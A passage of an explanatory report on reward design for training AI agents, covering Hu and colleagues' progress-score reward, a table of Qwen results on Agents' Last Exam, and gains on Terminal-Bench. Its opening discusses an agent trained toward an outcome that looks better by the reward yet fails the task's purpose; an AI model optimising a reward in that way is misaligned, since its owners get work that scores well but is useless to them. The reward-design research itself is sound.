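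Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the task. If the owner of the sales records can use a database that is 90 per cent complete, a reward of zero understated its value. But if an incomplete database is useless, the cautious agent has still been trained to fail, even though its result looks better.

To test the reward, Hu and colleagues trained the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways on the same tasks. The benchmark was the computing and maths part of Agents' Last Exam, and the reported percentages imply that it had 18 tasks:

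| Reward in training | Average score | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 6% |
| Final success only | 0.25 | 6% |
| Progress score itself at every turn, plus final success | 0.29 | 6% |
| Change in progress score, plus final success | 0.29 | 11% |

The results in the last column differ by a single task (one versus two), so the average scores are more informative. They suggest that rewarding progress helped, but they do not show that rewarding changes in progress was better than rewarding its level. Agents that earned the progress score itself at every turn made longer attempts, and more often ran out of room before submitting, than agents rewarded for changes in progress. Training on final success alone needed almost twice as much computing time per update as rewarding changes in progress.

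The same method also improved a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on tasks from other benchmarks. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 4 to 10 per cent on 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, and from 9 to 14 per cent on 22 tasks from version 3.0. It solved five of the 18 Agents' Last Exam tasks at least once in five attempts, up from three. GPT-6 Astra also solved five, but had a higher average score of 0.62, compared with 0.40 for Qwen3.8-27B.

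Tev's progress score depends on knowing the correct state of the work at every stage, which is possible because a program built each task backward from its solution. A half-finished film trailer has no single correct state, so Zhao and colleagues relied on a model to judge each turn.
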